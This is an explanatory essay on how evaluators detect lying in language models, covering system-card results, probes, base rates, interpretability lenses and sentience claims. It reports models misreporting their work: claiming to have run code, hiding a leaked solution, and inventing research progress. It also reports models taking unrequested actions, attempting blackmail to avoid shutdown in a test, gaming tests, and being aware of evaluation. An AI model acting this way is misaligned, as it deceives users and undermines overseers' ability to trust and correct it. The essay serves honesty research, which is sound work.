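Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from several honesty tests, including MASK's public examples. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than any Claude model since Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of its system card.

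Anthropic traced the drop to requests in system prompts for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, Mythos 5.1 identified the claims as false but called the request "low-harm" and complied. The model was therefore neither mistaken about the claims nor unable to report that they were false. Each answer was a lie only if the model meant someone to believe it, and a model can write a conspiracy theory on request without meaning anyone to believe it.

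Anthropic also tested for omission by giving models coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, such as in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. It may have been withholding the source, but nobody had asked where the solution came from, so a follow-up question would help. A model that readily names the source left it out because the request didn't elicit it, while one that claims to have worked out the solution itself has made a false statement.

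The same card also uses internal evidence. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and asked the investigator to find places where the model's internal states differed from what it wrote. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 had no way to run code but reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The autoencoder's descriptions at those words included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

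The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The internal reading adds evidence that the model represented the claim as false while making it, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake. But these autoencoders invent details, and a description that repeats what anyone can infer from the transcript is hard to verify. Changing the relevant activation and checking whether the model still makes the claim would give stronger evidence.

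In other sessions, the model took a major action that the user had not requested, while internally representing the user as having approved it. If that reading is right, the model would be mistaken rather than lying if it said the user had agreed. Internal evidence can therefore show that a model is sincere as well as that it is lying, though a model that wrongly believes it has permission may be just as dangerous as one that lies.

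None of this shows how common such cases are, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged and asked the investigator to look for discrepancies. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", meaning reasoning in a model's chain of thought about how someone will grade or reward it. This measure can catch a thought that the final answer leaves out, but only if the model writes it down. OpenAI notes that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

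Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a figure for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put in writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company calculated it. An investigator with interpretability tools reads each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

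This figure excludes transcripts in which the model recognised a test but the awareness affected nothing, because those score 5 or less. As cheema points out, it also doesn't measure how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. It is hard to apply a test's honesty score to ordinary use without knowing that.

### Probes as lie detectors

A probe trained on true and false statements can act as a simple lie detector by flagging answers that don't match the probe's output. Another approach compares a model's activations when told to be honest with its activations when told to be dishonest. Ren and colleagues used the difference to train Llama-2-13B, and its honesty score rose by 13.1%. Simply telling the model to be honest raised the score by 8.8%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the instruction worked better than the training.

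A direction found this way may represent "my instructions call for dishonesty" rather than "I am deceiving someone". A detector based on it could work well on instructed lies but miss uninstructed ones.

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tried to train probes that follow a model's belief instead of its output. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises, and kept those the model usually answered correctly. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to always answer "Yes" and once telling it to always answer "No". They labeled both versions with the true answer, so a probe that only predicted the model's next word would be wrong half the time.

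They tested three kinds of probe. One was ordinary logistic regression. The second used the difference between two averages as its direction:

θ = average activation when the true answer is yes − average activation when it is no

The third also allowed for the possibility that models represent positive and negated questions differently. Logistic regression was almost perfect on questions held back from training, and the other two reached about 90%. But the test may have been too easy unless the researchers put both copies of each question in the training set or both in the test set.

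Their method separates belief from forced output, but not from the model's usual answer. They kept only questions that the model normally got right, so the true answer and the usual answer were always the same. The probe could have learned to predict what the model would say without the instruction. That would be enough to detect a model that contradicts its usual answer under pressure, which MASK also detects, but it would not reveal a truth that the model never states.

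Even when a probe does read the truth, a lie detector built on it can mistake ordinary errors for lies. If the probe's errors in the logic experiment were spread evenly, such a detector would have flagged about 540 of Qwen3-0.6B's 600 wrong answers as lies, although a badly placed threshold was the main cause of those answers.

### Most flags can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when lies are rare. In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, and 1% of them are lies. The detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers.

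| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, or 15%, are lies. In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are lies, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are lies = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUC of about 0.98. Reporting only the AUC would make the detector look nearly perfect.

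The same detector is much more useful where lies are common. If 30% of the answers in a set of transcripts were lies, 89% of the detector's flags would be correct. That is a good reason to use internal readings on cases that another method has already flagged, as Anthropic did, although the results then provide little evidence about ordinary answers.

Failures to report make the problem worse because the model's internal state can look the same as when it lies. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 honest answers contradict something the model represents but failed to report, and the detector flags 90% of these too. It would then flag 270 of these honest answers, compared with 90 lies. A tester who confirmed the contradiction in all 360 cases and called them all lies would be wrong three times out of four. A more accurate probe would not help, since the probe already reads the internal state correctly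 in these cases.

### What the Jacobian lens found in alignment audits

The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation generally makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to tests that tempt Claude models to misbehave. In one, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model writes anything, the lens's lists include "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

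To find out whether the apparent recognition of a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words. They used six versions of the scenario and ran each one 30 times:

| | Unaltered model | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is good evidence that the model uses the information. An internal state can also be reportable, since the unaltered model usually wrote that it was in a test. The lens is most useful for the runs in which the model didn't write this. Even with the words removed, Sonnet 4.5 refused to commit blackmail in 93% of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong.

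The lens also revealed unvoiced judgements in audits of other models. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team, "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the lists. The model didn't mention the results and instead reported made-up research progress. The words in the lists suggest that it took the results for an attack, which may explain why it ignored them but doesn't excuse the invented progress.

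A single word on a list is a poor guide to what a model believes, because the word need not be about anything in particular. "Fake" appeared as Opus 4.6 planted a made-up bug in a codebase, and there it probably referred to the bug, whereas in the blackmail scenario it seemed to refer to the whole situation. "Fictional" also appeared when Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character, with no test involved. In another audit, "hiding" appeared before the model had anything to hide, which the researchers attribute to a system prompt that described the model's tool use as private.

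A word can also reflect what a model has learned about rather than what it is doing. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When asked to write an ordinary credit card validator, it had "secretly" and "fraud" on its lists. But such words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing cheating, before it had practised cheating. In a model trained to please biased reward models and conceal this, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. The words help to identify a model that needs further investigation, but they don't make its answer of 391 dishonest.

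Kaiser and Enderby list four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for treating an internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right, stay consistent when the question is reworded, work across subjects, and guide what the model does. The blackmail experiment is evidence that the group of test-related words meets the last condition. To check the first, researchers could compare how often the words appear in staged scenarios and in real ones that closely resemble them. Until that is done, "fake" is better evidence that a model is considering whether it is being tested than that it has concluded it is.

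A clean lens reading does not prove that a model is honest. The researchers do not claim that all strategic behaviour passes through representations the lens can read, and they suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might not.

### A hard case: denials of sentience

Language models usually deny having experiences. Some people suspect that training has taught the models to conceal what they believe about themselves. Nobody can check such a denial against the facts, so the evidence has to come from the models' reports and internal states.

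Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep doing so, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Gemini 2.0 Flash described an experience in 66% of 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, and the other five models in every trial. When asked the question without the exercise, Claude 4 Opus still described an experience every time, while the other six models never did.

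They then repeated the exercise with Llama 3.3 70B while changing some of its internal features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components, each with a short label. Suppressing features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" made the model claim to be conscious almost every time, and strengthening them made it do so much less often. We would expect the opposite if the claims of experience were deceptive, so the result could mean that the model's ordinary denials are deceptive.

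Much of that argument depends on the feature labels, which may be incomplete. Suppressing a roleplay feature might weaken the model's trained character as an assistant that denies having experiences, whether or not the denials are sincere. It might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question it is unsure about, as some concept injections did. Researchers could test for this bias by steering the same features while asking about other things the model is unsure of.

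Kaiser and Enderby asked open models of up to 70 billion parameters about 50 basic questions on consciousness. They asked each question and its negation about humans, language models in general and the model itself. The models said that humans are conscious and denied being conscious themselves, and larger Qwen models denied it more confidently than smaller ones. The three probes gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

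That is only modest evidence against a hidden belief in these models. If the probes learned to predict a model's usual answer, they would agree with its usual denial whether or not it was sincere. We also can't confirm that a probe trained on questions about bruises and cities works on questions about experience, because no question about a language model's experience has a known answer.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that most models deny experience when asked directly, and Kaiser and Enderby did not use the exercise that reversed the answers in the other study. By MASK's standard, a model that says no to a plain question and yes after an exercise in attention would have no consistent belief, so neither answer could be a lie. That seems the best description for now. These experiments show that claims of sentience depend heavily on the prompt, but they do not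 show that models believe one thing and say another.

Internal readings don't necessarily point to a hidden "yes", either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat some of its introspective answers internally as a scripted performance.

### A procedure for an evaluator

An evaluator who suspects that a model has lied can take the measurements in this order:

1. State the claim exactly, and establish the true answer independently of the model. Check that the model had the information or could have worked it out.
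2. Elicit the model's fullest report when nothing is at stake. Use several wordings, correct for any bias towards one answer, and allow time to reason.
3. Ask again in the situation that might tempt the model to lie. Add a control prompt with similar wording and length but nothing to gain from a false answer.
4. Read the internal states in all these runs, with a probe trained on other subjects. Measure its false-alarm rate on answers known to be honest, including honest mistakes.
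5. Edit the information that the probe reads, and see whether the model's other behaviour changes. An agent that says its tests passed but keeps trying to repair the failure is using the information that they failed.
6. Look for evidence of intention. Does the model give the false answer only to people whom it would help to mislead? Does its written reasoning mention a purpose?
7. Before publishing a rate of lying, estimate how many of the flags are likely to be false.

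Different patterns of results support different conclusions:

| Report with nothing at stake | Answer under temptation | Internal evidence under temptation | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | No sign of the right answer | Probably an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right answer decodable, but edits have no effect | Probably an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model uses the right answer | Failure to report, or concealment in both situations |
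| Right | Wrong, as with the control prompt | Any | The wording impaired the report |
| Right | Wrong, unlike with the control prompt | Model now acts on the wrong answer | The pressure changed its belief |
| Right | Wrong, unlike with the control prompt | Model still uses the right answer | A lie, if step 6 supports an intention to mislead |
| Right | Declines to answer | Any | Withholding, but not a lie |

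Outside testers without access to activations can still do most of this. They can detect when a question's wording affects the answer, and show that a false answer appears only when the model has an incentive to give it. They will find it harder to distinguish a lie from a changed belief, though an agent's actions sometimes show which it is.

The hardest result to interpret is a model that uses the right answer but reports the wrong one even when nothing is at stake. To separate inability from concealment, an evaluator can test many claims that are equally hard to report and vary only whether the truth would be inconvenient for the model. If the model misreports both kinds of claim, it probably can't report them correctly. If it misreports only the inconvenient ones, concealment is the better explanation.
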